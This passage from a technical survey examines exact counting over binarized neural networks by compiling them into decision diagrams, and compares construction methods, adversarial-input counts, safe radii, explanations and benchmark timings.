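Membership queries can identify nodes because each node of a reduced diagram represents one function of the bits still to come. In the diagram for the majority of three bits, the beginnings 01 and 10 share a node because adding the same last bit to both always gives the same majority. The beginnings 0 and 1 need separate nodes because adding 01 to them gives 001, whose majority is 0, and 101, whose majority is 1. The algorithm stores endings like this one and uses them to identify the node for a new beginning.

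Nakamura (2024), in *Query Learning Algorithm for Ordered Multi-Terminal Binary Decision Diagrams*, describes an algorithm that starts with a trivial diagram and makes an equivalence query. It uses the resulting counterexample to add what the diagram is missing, and repeats until the solver finds no more counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues report that a diagram with n nodes and m variables takes n equivalence queries and 6n² + n·log m membership queries. Nakamura's closer analysis lowers the coefficient of n² from 6 to 4. Nakamura also extends the algorithm to diagrams with more than two kinds of leaf, so that one diagram can represent many classes, but tests it on decision trees and random forests, not on neural networks.

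Learning avoids the large intermediate diagrams of direct encoding, because the diagram never exceeds its final size as it grows. But each equivalence query is a SAT problem, which can take exponential time, and learning may need as many of these queries as the diagram has nodes.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network that Shih, Darwiche and Choi had supplied. The network has 64 inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, and distinguishes 0s from 8s in 8-by-8-pixel images with 94% accuracy. One of the test images was a drawing of a smile, which the network classifies as a 0. The table shows the results for Hamming balls around this image, with direct encoding running on CUDD.

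| Radius | Inputs in the ball | Nodes, learning | Seconds, learning | Nodes, direct encoding | Seconds, direct encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 | 258 | 29.1 | 499 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 43,745 | 1,437 | 430 | 1,621 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 679,121 | 6,048 | 3,481 | 5,875 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 8,303,633 | 12,297 | 25,645 | 13,127 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 83,278,001 | – | over 8 hours | 31,067 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 704,494,193 | – | over 8 hours | 55,898 | 0.52 |

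The node counts differ because a learned diagram can output either value outside the ball, whereas a directly encoded one is always false there. The sizes are still similar, so the difference in time comes from how the diagrams are built. Learning took about 0.1 seconds per node at radius 2 and about 2 seconds per node at radius 5.

At radius 5, learning was probably slower than enumeration too. It took over seven hours, long enough to check every input in the ball by running this tiny network just 324 times a second. Nakamura's tighter upper limit on membership queries is still about 600 million for a diagram of this size, over 70 times the number of inputs in the ball.

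The learning algorithm is quick when the diagram is very small. Around an image of a 0, the network gave every input within five flips the same class, so the diagram was a single leaf, and the algorithm confirmed this in 1.7 seconds. At a radius of seven flips, the diagram had 2,202 nodes and the algorithm took 37 minutes to learn it, while direct encoding took a hundredth of a second.

### Neurons with arbitrary weights

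Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile a network neuron by neuron. Unlike in the BNNs described so far, the weights in their networks can be real numbers, though the neurons still receive and output bits. One can train such a network with a smooth activation function and then replace that function with a step function. Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023) report in *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* that this replacement reduced one such network's accuracy from 99.73% to 99.22%.

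A diagram for a neuron with real weights must track a weighted sum, not just a number of agreements, and almost every setting of the bits read so far can produce a different sum. An algorithm that Chan and Darwiche published in 2003 handles this case, but its diagram for n inputs can have on the order of 2^(n/2) nodes.

Integer weights make the problem easier, because many settings lead to the same sum. Let W be the total of the weights' absolute values. The running sum lies between −W and W, so the diagram needs at most 2W + 1 nodes for each variable, or on the order of nW in all. If every weight is +1 or −1, W equals n and the bound is on the order of n², which matches the grid used in direct encoding. Shi and colleagues' algorithm also takes time proportional to nW. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial. Its time is polynomial in the size of the weights but exponential in their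 number of digits, since each additional decimal digit makes W ten times larger.

Real weights therefore have to be rounded first. Tang and colleagues tested a version that divides the weights and the bias by the largest absolute value among them, multiplies by 10^p, where p is the number of digits to keep, and rounds down. The resulting diagram is exact for the rounded neuron, but its output can differ from the original neuron's on inputs whose weighted sum is close to zero. Any count made from it is therefore exact for a slightly different network.

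Whether rounding is worthwhile depends on how many inputs the neuron has. For a neuron with 100 inputs and two-digit weights, nW is at most a million, while 2^(n/2) is about 10^15. For a neuron with nine inputs, nW can be as high as 8,100, while 2^(n/2) is only 23. Each extra digit brings the rounded network closer to the original but raises the limit on the diagram's size tenfold.

### Growing a diagram by boosting

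Tang and colleagues' own method needs no rounding. It uses boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. Each weak classifier is a single input bit or its negation, and the combined classifier is a diagram that grows one layer at a time. All the nodes in a layer test the same bit, but a later layer can test that bit again. The diagram is therefore not an ordered BDD, and the method doesn't require a variable order in advance.

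The algorithm starts from the neuron's complete truth table, with 2^n rows, and repeats these steps:

1. Find the bit that best predicts the output, giving most weight to nodes that many rows reach and where true and false outputs are most mixed. Add a layer that tests this bit.
2. Wherever all the rows that reach a new node have the same output, replace the node with a leaf.
3. Merge nodes that have similar proportions of true outputs.
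4. Stop once a measure of the remaining mixture falls below a chosen error ε.

The approximation is in step 3. A reduced BDD merges two nodes only if they represent the same function, but this algorithm also merges nodes that have similar proportions of true outputs. Later layers separate the rows that the algorithm wrongly grouped together. When the algorithm stops, the diagram is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the rows. If ε is 1/2^n, that means less than one row, so the diagram has no errors.

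The guaranteed size depends on the neuron's margin ρ, which measures how far the weighted sum stays from zero. For given weights and bias, it is the smallest absolute value of the sum over all inputs, divided by the total of the weights' absolute values. Many choices of weights and bias give the same function, and ρ is the largest value that any of them achieves. The diagram's size is at most on the order of

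(n/ρ⁴) · (n + ln(1/ρ)).

This guarantee is of little use for BNNs in the strict sense. A neuron that computes "at least k of n" has a margin of 1/n, so the bound grows roughly as n⁶, while the grid never has many more than n²/4 nodes. The truth table also restricts the method to neurons with few inputs, because it has 512 rows for nine inputs and would have 2^100 for 100 inputs.

Tang and colleagues tested their method on ten small convolutional networks that distinguish 0s from 1s in images of 16 by 16 pixels. Each first-layer neuron reads a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. They converted every neuron's diagram into logic gates and connected them, which produced circuits of 3,226 gates on average. Chan and Darwiche's algorithm produced 5,093 gates, even with the best of 100 random variable orders, and rounded weights produced between 37,474 and 57,511. Finding how many pixel flips it takes to change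 the class of sample images took 4,908 seconds on average with the boosted diagrams, 6,412 seconds with Chan and Darwiche's, and over ten hours with rounded weights. Compared with Chan and Darwiche's algorithm, boosting reduced circuit size by about a third and analysis time by about a quarter, which is useful but does not change the size of network that can be analysed.

### Putting the neurons together

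A compiler that builds a separate diagram for each neuron must then combine the diagrams. One way is to start with the output neuron's diagram, whose variables are the hidden neurons' outputs, and replace each variable with the diagram of the neuron that computes it. Brassart and Simon timed this procedure in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (2025), using networks with real weights, one hidden layer and a single output.

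| Inputs (with 10 hidden neurons) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds | 0.018 | 0.18 | 3.54 | 102.5 | 2,693 |

| Hidden neurons (with 15 inputs) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average seconds | 0.80 | 3.39 | 18.4 | 115.3 | 956.8 |

Going from 20 to 25 inputs multiplied the time by 26 and the number of possible inputs by 32, so the method scales only slightly better than enumeration. The results are even worse for 15 inputs, where building the diagram for a network with 25 hidden neurons took 16 minutes, although there are only 32,768 possible inputs and a reduced diagram on 15 variables can have at most 4,351 nodes. Almost all of that time must have gone into intermediate work, since the final diagram is small whatever the network computes.

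Brassart and Simon respond by compiling only part of the system. They train a few small networks alongside a large one, and the system's output is positive whenever any network's output is. A property proved for a small network's positive decisions therefore holds for the whole system on those inputs. With one small network per system, these decisions made up between 75% and 94% of all positive decisions on four datasets. The large network cannot correct a small network's false positives, and the method does not yet cover negative decisions.

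### Sentential decision diagrams and other circuits

Shi and colleagues also compile networks into sentential decision diagrams (SDDs). A BDD node branches on one variable, whereas an SDD branches on groups of assignments to several variables, as *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains. In place of a variable order, an SDD has a variable tree, a binary tree with one variable at each leaf. Each fork in the tree divides the variables below it into a left set and a right set. The SDD for that fork is a list of pairs

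(F₁, G₁), (F₂, G₂), …, (Fₖ, Gₖ),

where each F is a condition on the left variables and each G is a condition on the right ones. Every assignment to the left variables satisfies exactly one F, and the G paired with it gives the value of the function. The conditions are themselves SDDs for lower parts of the tree.

Take "at least two of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true", with x₁ and x₂ on the left. There are three pairs:

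- If neither x₁ nor x₂ is true, both x₃ and x₄ must be.
- If exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, at least one of x₃ and x₄ must be.
- If both x₁ and x₂ are true, x₃ and x₄ can have any values.

We count by multiplying within each pair and adding the products, which gives 1 · 1 + 2 · 3 + 1 · 4 = 11 of the 16 inputs.

Ordered BDDs correspond to the special case in which every fork separates a single variable from the rest, as *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF* (2025) describes. With other trees, some functions have SDDs of polynomial size even though all their ordered BDDs are exponentially large. Combining two SDDs still takes time proportional to the product of their sizes.

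For this reason, Tang and colleagues expect smaller circuits to yield smaller SDDs, but they report sizes only for the circuits. Their networks have 256 inputs, but the circuits stay small because each first-layer neuron reads only nine pixels. In Brassart and Simon's networks, by contrast, every hidden neuron reads every input.

SDDs belong to a broader class of circuits on which counting is easy. The branches of an "and" share no variables, so their counts multiply, and at most one branch of an "or" can be true at a time, so their counts add. The compiler d4 targets this broader class. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), it can handle formulas that no SDD compiler can, such as 6-by-6 Sudoku puzzles, though not yet 9-by-9 ones. However, the resulting circuits are harder to combine with one another than SDDs are.

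In *Compiling Neural Network Classifiers into Boolean Circuits for Efficient Shap-Score Computation*, Bertossi and León compile binary networks into circuits of this broader class. They use the circuits to calculate Shap scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to a decision, and find this much faster than running the network many times. *From Constraints to Causality* (2026) also aims to explain decisions, and translates BNNs into Petri nets, diagrams that show a process as a sequence of steps. Comparing the steps for two inputs can show which neuron is responsible for a change of decision, but the method is not meant for counting.

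### Tensor trains

*Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* (Onaka, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) proposes representing Boolean functions as tensor trains, which physicists first used to describe quantum systems. A tensor train has two matrices for each variable, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. To evaluate the function, we pick the matrix for each variable's value and multiply the chosen matrices in order. The first matrix has a single row and the last a single column, so the product is a single number, 0 or 1.

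For the function "x₁ or not-x₂", the matrices for x₁ are the row (1, 0) when x₁ is 0 and the row (0, 1) when x₁ is 1. The matrices for x₂ are the column (1, 1) when x₂ is 0 and the column (0, 1) when x₂ is 1. On the input 01, we multiply the row (1, 0) by the column (0, 1) and get 0, so the function is false. To count the inputs that make the function true, we add the two matrices for each variable and multiply the sums. The row (1, 1) times the column (1, 2) gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the function is true for three of the four inputs.

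Onaka and colleagues prove that any ordered BDD has an equivalent tensor train that is at most polynomially larger, and that for some functions the tensor train is exponentially smaller. A function's values can be arranged in a table with one row for each setting of the first few bits and one column for each setting of the rest. An ordered BDD needs a separate node for each distinct row. A tensor train can be smaller because it needs only enough rows to produce the others by addition and subtraction.

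A single BNN neuron offers no such saving. Each running total of true literals gives a different row, and apart from the row of zeros, none of them is a combination of the others. Any benefit for BNNs would have to come from diagrams that describe many neurons together.

Tensor trains support the same polynomial-time operations as ordered BDDs, including counting, negation, combining two functions and eliminating one variable. Onaka and colleagues prove that, as with ordered BDDs, combining an unlimited number of functions or eliminating an unlimited number of variables cannot always be done in polynomial time. A compiler for BNNs has to combine a function for every neuron, so tensor trains would help only if the intermediate results stayed small. The theorems do not show whether they would.

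## What can be read off the finished diagram?

Many questions about the network can be answered in a single pass over the nodes of the finished class diagrams, but a few require combining diagrams again.

### Counting adversarial inputs

The number of adversarial inputs is the size of the region minus the number of inputs in the diagram of the centre's class. Zhang and colleagues switched from the true class in BDD4BNN to the predicted class in BNNQuanalyst, so the centre no longer counts as adversarial when the network misclassifies it.

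Zhang and colleagues report that the diagrams for the network 100:100:50:10 and balls of radius 4 have 870,294 nodes on average. CUDD took 4.6 seconds to do the counting, out of about 21 minutes for the whole analysis. The table shows the average counts around 30 MNIST images (28 for the last entry) and the fraction of the ball they make up.

| Network | Test accuracy | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 4 |
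|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100:50:20:10 | 71.1% | 884 (17.5%) | 36,490 (21.9%) | 1,093,783 (26.8%) |
| 100:100:10 | 75.2% | 882 (17.5%) | 35,587 (21.3%) | 996,677 (24.4%) |
| 100:100:50:10 | 77.4% | 673 (13.3%) | 33,915 (20.3%) | 869,715 (21.3%) |

More than a fifth of the images within four pixel flips of the central image get a different label from it. The networks are weak classifiers that mislabel roughly a quarter of the MNIST test images. The averages also hide large differences between images. Zhang and colleagues looked more closely at ten images, one of each digit. Within two pixel flips, the most accurate of the three networks had adversarial inputs around every image except the 1.

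The diagram of any other class gives the number of adversarial inputs with that label. This count is useful when some errors are worse than others. For example, it may be acceptable to mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for a car. A count of zero proves that no input in the region gets that label.

The 100:100:50:10 network classified most adversarial inputs near the 0 as 2, most near the 8 as 1, and most near the 5 and the 9 as 4. It classified no image within two flips of the 9 as 0, 1 or 2. A network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50 neurons made fewer kinds of error, classifying every adversarial input within four flips of the ten images as 3, 4 or 9.

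### The largest safe radius

An analyst may also want to know how far the ball can grow before more than a fraction ε of its inputs are adversarial. BNNQuanalyst changes the radius one step at a time:

1. Build the class diagrams for a starting radius and compute the adversarial fraction.
2. If the fraction is above ε, combine each class diagram with the grid for the next smaller ball, using "and". Repeat until the fraction is at most ε.
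3. If the fraction is at most ε to begin with, encode the network on the inputs at exactly the next distance and join the results to the existing diagrams, using "or". Repeat until the fraction exceeds ε, and report the radius before that.

The search can reuse the existing diagrams when it shrinks the ball. Growing the ball saves less work, because most of the inputs in the larger ball are new. The fraction can fall again at a larger radius, so unless ε = 0, there may be safe radii beyond the one the search reports.

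Zhang and colleagues ran the search on four networks and the same ten images, with thresholds of 0 and 3% and a starting radius of 3. Of the 80 searches, 73 finished. The other seven ran out of time or memory but still gave a safe radius. At the zero threshold, the three networks with 100 inputs had a safe radius of 0 in 18 of 30 cases, so flipping one particular pixel was enough to change the class.

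The safe radius can depend heavily on the threshold. For the image of a 4, the 100:100:50:10 network had a safe radius of 0 at the zero threshold but 2 at the 3% threshold. At least one single flip changes the class, but at most 3% of all the images within two flips are adversarial.

For the network with 784 inputs, the safe radius at the zero threshold ranged from 1 to at least 6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this network is more robust than the others, but some of the difference may come from the image resolution, because six pixels are less than 0.8% of a 784-pixel image, while one pixel is 1% of a 100-pixel image.

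### Two classifiers with similar accuracy

At the zero threshold, the safe radius plus one is the smallest number of flips that changes the class. Shi and colleagues call this number the robustness of an input, and they call its average over all possible inputs the robustness of the model.

An ordered BDD for a two-class network gives the robustness of one input in a single pass from the leaves up. The leaf for the opposite class gets the value 0 and the leaf for the input's own class gets infinity. Every other node gets the smaller of two numbers: the value at the end of the edge the input follows, and one plus the value at the end of the other edge.

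Computing the average robustness takes more work. Let h₁ be the function that is true for the inputs in one class. Fixing each variable in h₁ to 0 or to 1 gives two functions per variable, and h₂ is the conjunction of all these functions. It is true for the inputs that stay in the class whichever single bit we flip, so their robustness is at least 2. The same step turns h₂ into h₃, and so on. The number of inputs in the class with robustness exactly k is the number that satisfy hₖ minus the number that satisfy hₖ₊₁.

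The small network worked by hand earlier puts an input in class A when "x₁ or x₃" is true, which holds for six of the eight inputs. The function h₂ is "x₁ and x₃", which holds for two inputs, and h₃ is never true. Class A therefore has four inputs with robustness 1 and two with robustness 2. Both inputs in class B have robustness 1, so the average robustness is (4 + 4 + 2)/8 = 1.25. On larger networks, the repeated conjunctions can take exponential time.

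Shi and colleagues applied these measures to two small convolutional networks that distinguish 1s from 2s in 16-by-16-pixel images. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in the random seed used in training. Shi and colleagues compiled both exactly into SDDs, which support the same operations.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
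| Average robustness over all possible images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The networks' accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, which gives little indication that their average robustness over all images differs by a factor of more than three. But that average covers 2^256 images, nearly all of which look like random static. On the test images, the first network is still more robust, but only by a factor of 1.7, and both networks are less robust than they are on average over all images. We also can't tell from one pair of networks how common such gaps are.

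### Which bits settle the decision

A prime-implicant explanation is a set of bit values such that every input in the region with those values gets the same class, and this is no longer true if we drop any of them. In the small network, the input 111 is in class A and has two such explanations, x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 1. The input 000 is in class B and has only one, which combines x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0.

To test a candidate explanation, we fix its bits in the diagram of the class and in the diagram of the region. If the two results are the same, every input in the region with those bits is in the class. To find an explanation, we start with all the bits of an input and drop them one at a time, as long as the test succeeds. Dropping them in a different order may give a different explanation. BNNQuanalyst uses CUDD functions that find prime implicants directly.

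*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes the complete reason, a formula that contains all the explanations of one decision. An algorithm can compute it from an ordered BDD in linear time. For the input 111, the complete reason is "x₁ or x₃". The formula also gives the minimal changes that would alter the decision, and here the only such change is to flip both x₁ and x₃.

A class's essential features are the bit values that all its inputs in the region share. Class B contains 000 and 010, so its essential features are x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0. Class A has none, because no bit has the same value in all six of its inputs. Essential features are necessary for being in the class but may not be sufficient. Matching a prime-implicant explanation guarantees that an input is in the class, though some inputs in the class may not match it.

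Zhang and colleagues computed both for the network with 784 inputs. They first let the 28 pixels in the top row vary and fixed the rest, which gives about 268 million versions of each image. The network classified every version of the 0 correctly. For the 1, they found values for some of the row's pixels that make the network classify the image as a 4 whatever the rest of the row contains.

They then took balls of radius 4 around the 8 and the 9 and computed the essential features of the images that the network classified as 4. If an essential feature differs from the original image, that pixel is flipped in all of these misclassified images; otherwise it is flipped in none of them.

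Such explanations are exact, but users can easily draw broader conclusions from them than they support. The result for the top row holds for one image of a 0 with all its other pixels unchanged, and may not hold for other 0s. A decision can have many explanations, so the choice of which one a tool shows is arbitrary. The complete reason avoids this choice, but Darwiche notes that it can be too complex for people to interpret.

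An explanation may also have nothing to do with what a person would recognize in the image. Shi and colleagues compiled a network that distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, the shortest explanation consisted of three white pixels out of 256. An eighth of all possible images have these three pixels white, and the network classifies every one of them as a 0. When Shi and colleagues set the other pixels to make the image look like a 1, the network still classified it as a 0. The explanation is correct about the network's behaviour, but it is no evidence that the network has learned the shape of a 0.

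The same compiled network also showed which pixels had no effect on any decision. Some were at the right and bottom edges, where the network's filters did not reach. Others formed a block nearer the middle that only one filter covered, and the network's output did not depend on that filter.

### Drawing samples and weighting the inputs

The counts stored at the nodes also let us draw inputs uniformly from the set a diagram represents. We start at the root and, at each node, choose an edge with probability proportional to its contribution to the node's count. For any bit that an edge skips, we flip a fair coin.

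In the diagram for the majority of three bits, the root's edges contribute 1 and 3, so we set x₁ to 1 with probability 3/4. If x₁ is 1, the next node's edges contribute 1 and 2, so we set x₂ to 1 with probability 2/3. If x₂ is also 1, x₃ can take either value, so we choose each with probability 1/2. The inputs 110 and 111 therefore each have probability 3/4 · 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/4, as do the other two inputs with a majority of ones. A sample takes at most one step per variable. To sample adversarial inputs, we pick a wrong class with probability proportional to its count and then draw from its diagram. This works equally well when adversarial inputs are so rare that random draws from the region would almost never find one.

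The inputs need not be equally likely. If the bits are independent and bit i is 1 with probability pᵢ, we can compute the probability that the function is true in the same single pass. Leaf 0 gets the value 0 and leaf 1 gets the value 1. For a node that tests bit i,

value = (1 − pᵢ) · value(low) + pᵢ · value(high).

Skipped variables need no correction here, because the probabilities of their two values add up to 1. If each of three bits is 1 with probability 0.9, the diagram gives a probability of 0.972 for a majority of ones, compared with 0.5 when all inputs are equally likely. If the region is only part of the input space, we divide by the region's probability, which we compute from its own diagram.

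Weighting inputs by their probability can change the answer greatly. Images with exactly four flipped pixels make up 96% of the ball of radius 4 around a 100-bit image. If noise flips each pixel independently with probability 1%, however, only 1.5% of the noisy images in the ball have four flips, and about 74% have at most one. The adversarial fraction under this noise therefore depends mostly on images with at most one flip, which hardly affect the plain count.

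SHAP scores are also based on weighted counts. To score a feature, we fix some of the other features at the input's values and measure how much the network's expected output changes when we fix this feature as well. The score is a weighted average of this change over all choices of which other features to fix. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves that, with independent features, computing the score takes polynomial time on ordered BDDs and on the broader class of circuits that includes SDDs. If the branches of an "and" may share variables, or several branches of an "or" may be true at once, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula.

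Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, timed the method on a BNN with 13 inputs that predicts whether house prices in a Californian neighbourhood are above average. Scoring all the features of 100 inputs took 7.7 hours directly from the definition of the Shap score and 4.2 minutes on the compiled circuit, after 1.3 hours of compilation. The network has only 8,192 possible inputs and they computed all the labels in advance, so the 7.7 hours went mainly into the sums over sets of features.

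### Counting over realistic images

Pixels in real images are not independent. A white pixel in a handwritten digit usually has white neighbours because it is part of a stroke. Bertossi and León point out that neither the uniform distribution nor one with independent features captures these dependencies.

The single pass works only when the bits are independent. The remaining bits then have the same probabilities whichever values of the earlier bits led to a node, so one value per node is enough. If the bits depend on one another, two sets of earlier values can lead to the same node but give the remaining bits different probabilities, and the node then needs a separate value for each case.

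If each pixel depends only on its neighbours to the left and above, and the diagram tests the pixels row by row, the calculation has to keep track of the last full row of pixels. A row has 1,024 possible settings in a 10 by 10 pixel image and about 268 million in a full MNIST image, and each node may need a value for every setting.

Even with unlimited computing power, we would need to know the distribution. Nobody has an exact formula for how likely each possible image of a handwritten digit is, so the result would be exact only for a model of such images, and any error in the model would carry over to the count. Bertossi and León suggest using the frequencies in a dataset instead when computing Shap scores. For a failure rate, this means running the network on the images in the dataset, which requires no diagram.

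## How large a network and input region has exact counting handled?

The largest exact counts for fully binarized networks come from experiments with BDD4BNN and BNNQuanalyst. The diagrams have handled every possible input for networks with up to 36 input bits, and small regions around a single image for networks with 784 input bits and 200 hidden neurons. But many of these regions are so small that running the network on every input in them would probably have been faster than building the diagram.

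### The test networks

Zhang and colleagues tested BNNQuanalyst on 16 networks. Twelve classify MNIST digits and four classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. The smallest networks take 16 bits as input, or 4 by 4 pixels, and the largest take all 784 pixels of the original images. Each network has between one and four internal blocks, with 10 to 100 neurons per block. Every run was limited to eight hours and 256 gigabytes of memory.

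Exact counting has so far handled only networks that are much less accurate than BNNs can be on the same task. The best MNIST network, 784:50:50:50:50:10, labels 86.95% of the test images correctly. The smallest labels 15% correctly, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The four Fashion-MNIST networks are between 39% and 50% accurate. The best BNN that Courbariaux and colleagues trained in 2016 was over 99% accurate on MNIST, but it had thousands of neurons in each hidden layer.

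### Every possible input

Zhang and colleagues tested the full input space on the five smallest networks. Each node count in the table is the total for the diagrams of all ten classes.

| Network | Possible inputs | Nodes | Seconds, 1 worker | Seconds, 39 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:25:20:10 | 65,536 | 16,834 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| 16:64:32:20:10 | 65,536 | 19,535 | 13.2 | 0.96 |
| 25:25:25:20:10 | 33,554,432 | 5,071,376 | 207 | 13.1 |
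| 36:15:10:10 | 68,719,476,736 | 153,448,311 | 2,412 | 111 |
| 64:10:10 | 1.8 × 10^19 | – | over 8 hours | over 8 hours |

The network that failed has ten hidden neurons, fewer than any of the others, but 64 input bits. Zhang and colleagues say that BNNQuanalyst cannot handle the 11 larger networks over the full input space either, but they give no measurements for them.

The diagrams save more space as the number of input bits grows. The 16-bit networks have only three to four times as many possible inputs as diagram nodes, while the 36-bit network has 448 times as many. But the 36-bit network's diagram still has 30 times as many nodes as the 25-bit network's, even though the network has 25 hidden neurons rather than 70.

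The number of input bits alone does not set the limit. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi and colleagues compiled convolutional networks with 256 input bits into SDDs that cover all 2^256 possible images, or about 10^77. The SDDs for the two networks that distinguish 1s from 2s had 1,298 and 203 nodes, and the SDD for the network that distinguishes 0s from 1s had 5,900. These networks have real-valued weights, so they are not strictly BNNs.

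Their structure also makes compilation easier. A first-layer neuron reads 3 by 3 pixels, and a second-layer neuron reads 2 by 2 of the first layer's outputs. With the spacing between these patches, the network's decision can depend on at most 13 by 13 pixels, or 169 of the 256. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, by contrast, every neuron in the first block reads every input bit.

Exact counting can also handle a single neuron that reads many bits. Shi and colleagues trained individual neurons on all 256 pixels to distinguish 0s from 1s. With weights rounded to two digits, the neurons classified 98.6% of test images correctly, and their diagrams fitted in memory. With five digits, all ten attempts to build the diagrams ran out of memory. If the weights were +1 and −1, the grid for such a neuron would need at most 16,512 internal nodes to cover all 2^256 inputs.

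### Regions around an image

Zhang and colleagues tested the 12 larger networks on Hamming balls around ten images, one from each class, which gives 120 cases for each radius. With 39 workers, BNNQuanalyst finished every case at radii 2 and 3, 119 cases at radius 4 and 95 at radius 5. Of the 25 failures at radius 5, 21 ran out of memory and four reached the time limit. A single worker finished 112 cases at radius 4 and 86 at radius 5, so the extra workers added only seven cases at radius 4 and nine at radius 5.

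The experiments also included regions in which 10, 15, 20 or 25 randomly chosen pixels were free and the rest were fixed. With 39 workers, all of these runs finished. The table gives average times in seconds for the runs that finished.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | Radius 3 | Radius 4 | Radius 5 | 25 free bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64:10:10 | MNIST | 49.2% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
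| 100:50:10 | MNIST | 73.3% | 2.01 | 9.43 | 84.5 | 28.1 |
| 100:100:10 | MNIST | 75.2% | 3.26 | 64.0 | 734 | 219 |
| 100:50:20:10 | MNIST | 71.1% | 1.71 | 5.62 | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| 100:100:50:10 | MNIST | 77.4% | 5.94 | 44.7 | 1,086 (8 of 10) | 379 |
| 400:100:10 | MNIST | 83.4% | 30.3 | 401 | 8,938 (2 of 10) | 99.9 |
| 784:100:10 | MNIST | 85.1% | 102 | 1,962 (9 of 10) | 5,702 (2 of 10) | 120 |
| 784:50:50:50:50:10 | MNIST | 87.0% | 44.7 | 37.9 | 272 | 30.7 |
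| 100:100:10 | Fashion-MNIST | 50.0% | 2.18 | 36.6 | 734 | 303 |
| 100:50:20:10 | Fashion-MNIST | 39.4% | 0.56 | 7.00 | 97.2 | 48.3 |
| 100:100:50:10 | Fashion-MNIST | 50.4% | 4.66 | 60.2 | 1,621 (9 of 10) | 485 |
| 784:100:10 | Fashion-MNIST | 50.3% | 56.9 | 782 | 14,561 (4 of 10) | 103 |

The averages leave out failed runs, which makes the method look faster than it is. For example, the average of 5,702 seconds for the 784:100:10 network on MNIST covers only the two images whose runs finished, and these were probably among the easiest.

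The earlier experiments with BDD4BNN tested slightly larger radii and slightly more free bits, using a single processor core and 128 gigabytes of memory. At radius 6, Zhang and colleagues finished 48 of 80 cases. With 30 free bits, which allow about a billion inputs, the network 784:50:50:50:50:10 took 14 minutes on average. The networks 100:100:10 and 100:100:50:10 ran out of memory on all ten images in both tests.

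### Width and depth

Wider layers made the construction slower in every comparison, while additional layers had mixed effects. Widening 100:50:10 to 100:100:10 multiplied the time by almost nine at radius 5 and by almost eight with 25 free bits. Adding a block of 20 neurons to 100:50:10 cut the time from 84 to 50 seconds at radius 5 but raised it from 28 to 44 seconds with 25 free bits.

The contrast is greatest between the two MNIST networks that take full-size images as input. The network 784:50:50:50:50:10 has twice as many hidden neurons as 784:100:10, but only half as many in each layer. At radius 5, BNNQuanalyst finished all ten images for the deeper network in under five minutes on average, but failed on eight of the ten for the wider one.

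The width of the first layer seems to be especially important. Zhang and colleagues also tested 784:30:50:50:50:10, which differs from 784:50:50:50:50:10 only in having 30 neurons in its first layer instead of 50. At radius 5, the narrower network took 12 seconds on average, and the wider one took 403 seconds. The narrower network was also slightly more accurate, at 88.23%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer is probably the main factor in how much computation exact counting takes. The evidence supports this, but they tested only one trained network for each architecture and dataset, and training can also affect the result. The two 100:100:10 networks, one for each dataset, both took 734 seconds at radius 5, whereas one of the two 100:50:20:10 networks took twice as long as the other.

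### Would enumeration have been faster?

Neither of Zhang and colleagues' papers reports how long it would take to count by enumeration, which means running the network on every input in the region. The papers compare their tools with the learning algorithm and with an approximate model counter. Direct encoding was much faster than both, but the results don't show that enumeration would have been too slow for these regions.

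The diagram sizes are a reason for doubt. The table shows the average size of the predicted class's diagram over 30 images for the MNIST network 100:100:10.

| Radius | Inputs in the ball | Nodes in the diagram | Inputs per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 2,115 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 166,751 | 42,545 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 625,142 | 6.5 |

The diagram is only about two to seven times smaller than a list of all the inputs in the ball. The difference in memory is even smaller, because each node stores a variable and links to two other nodes, while each input in the list can be stored as the positions of at most four flipped pixels. Enumeration can also avoid storing the list by generating the inputs one at a time and keeping a running count for each class, so it would not have run out of memory as BNNQuanalyst did.

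The construction times also support this, because they grew almost in proportion to the number of inputs, as the time for enumeration would. With one worker, BNNQuanalyst took an average of 33 seconds at radius 3, 778 at radius 4 and 13,952 at radius 5 for this network. Dividing the number of inputs in each ball by these times gives about 5,100, 5,300 and 5,700 inputs per second.

Enumeration should be able to process many more than 5,700 inputs per second. The network has 110 neurons, including the ten in the output block, and each reads 100 bits. A processor handles 64 bits at a time, so each neuron needs two XNOR operations, each followed by a count of the ones. At a million inputs per second, one of the machine's 2.2-gigahertz cores would have 2,200 clock cycles for each input, or ten for each of the 220 pairs of operations. That seems achievable, but it is only an estimate.

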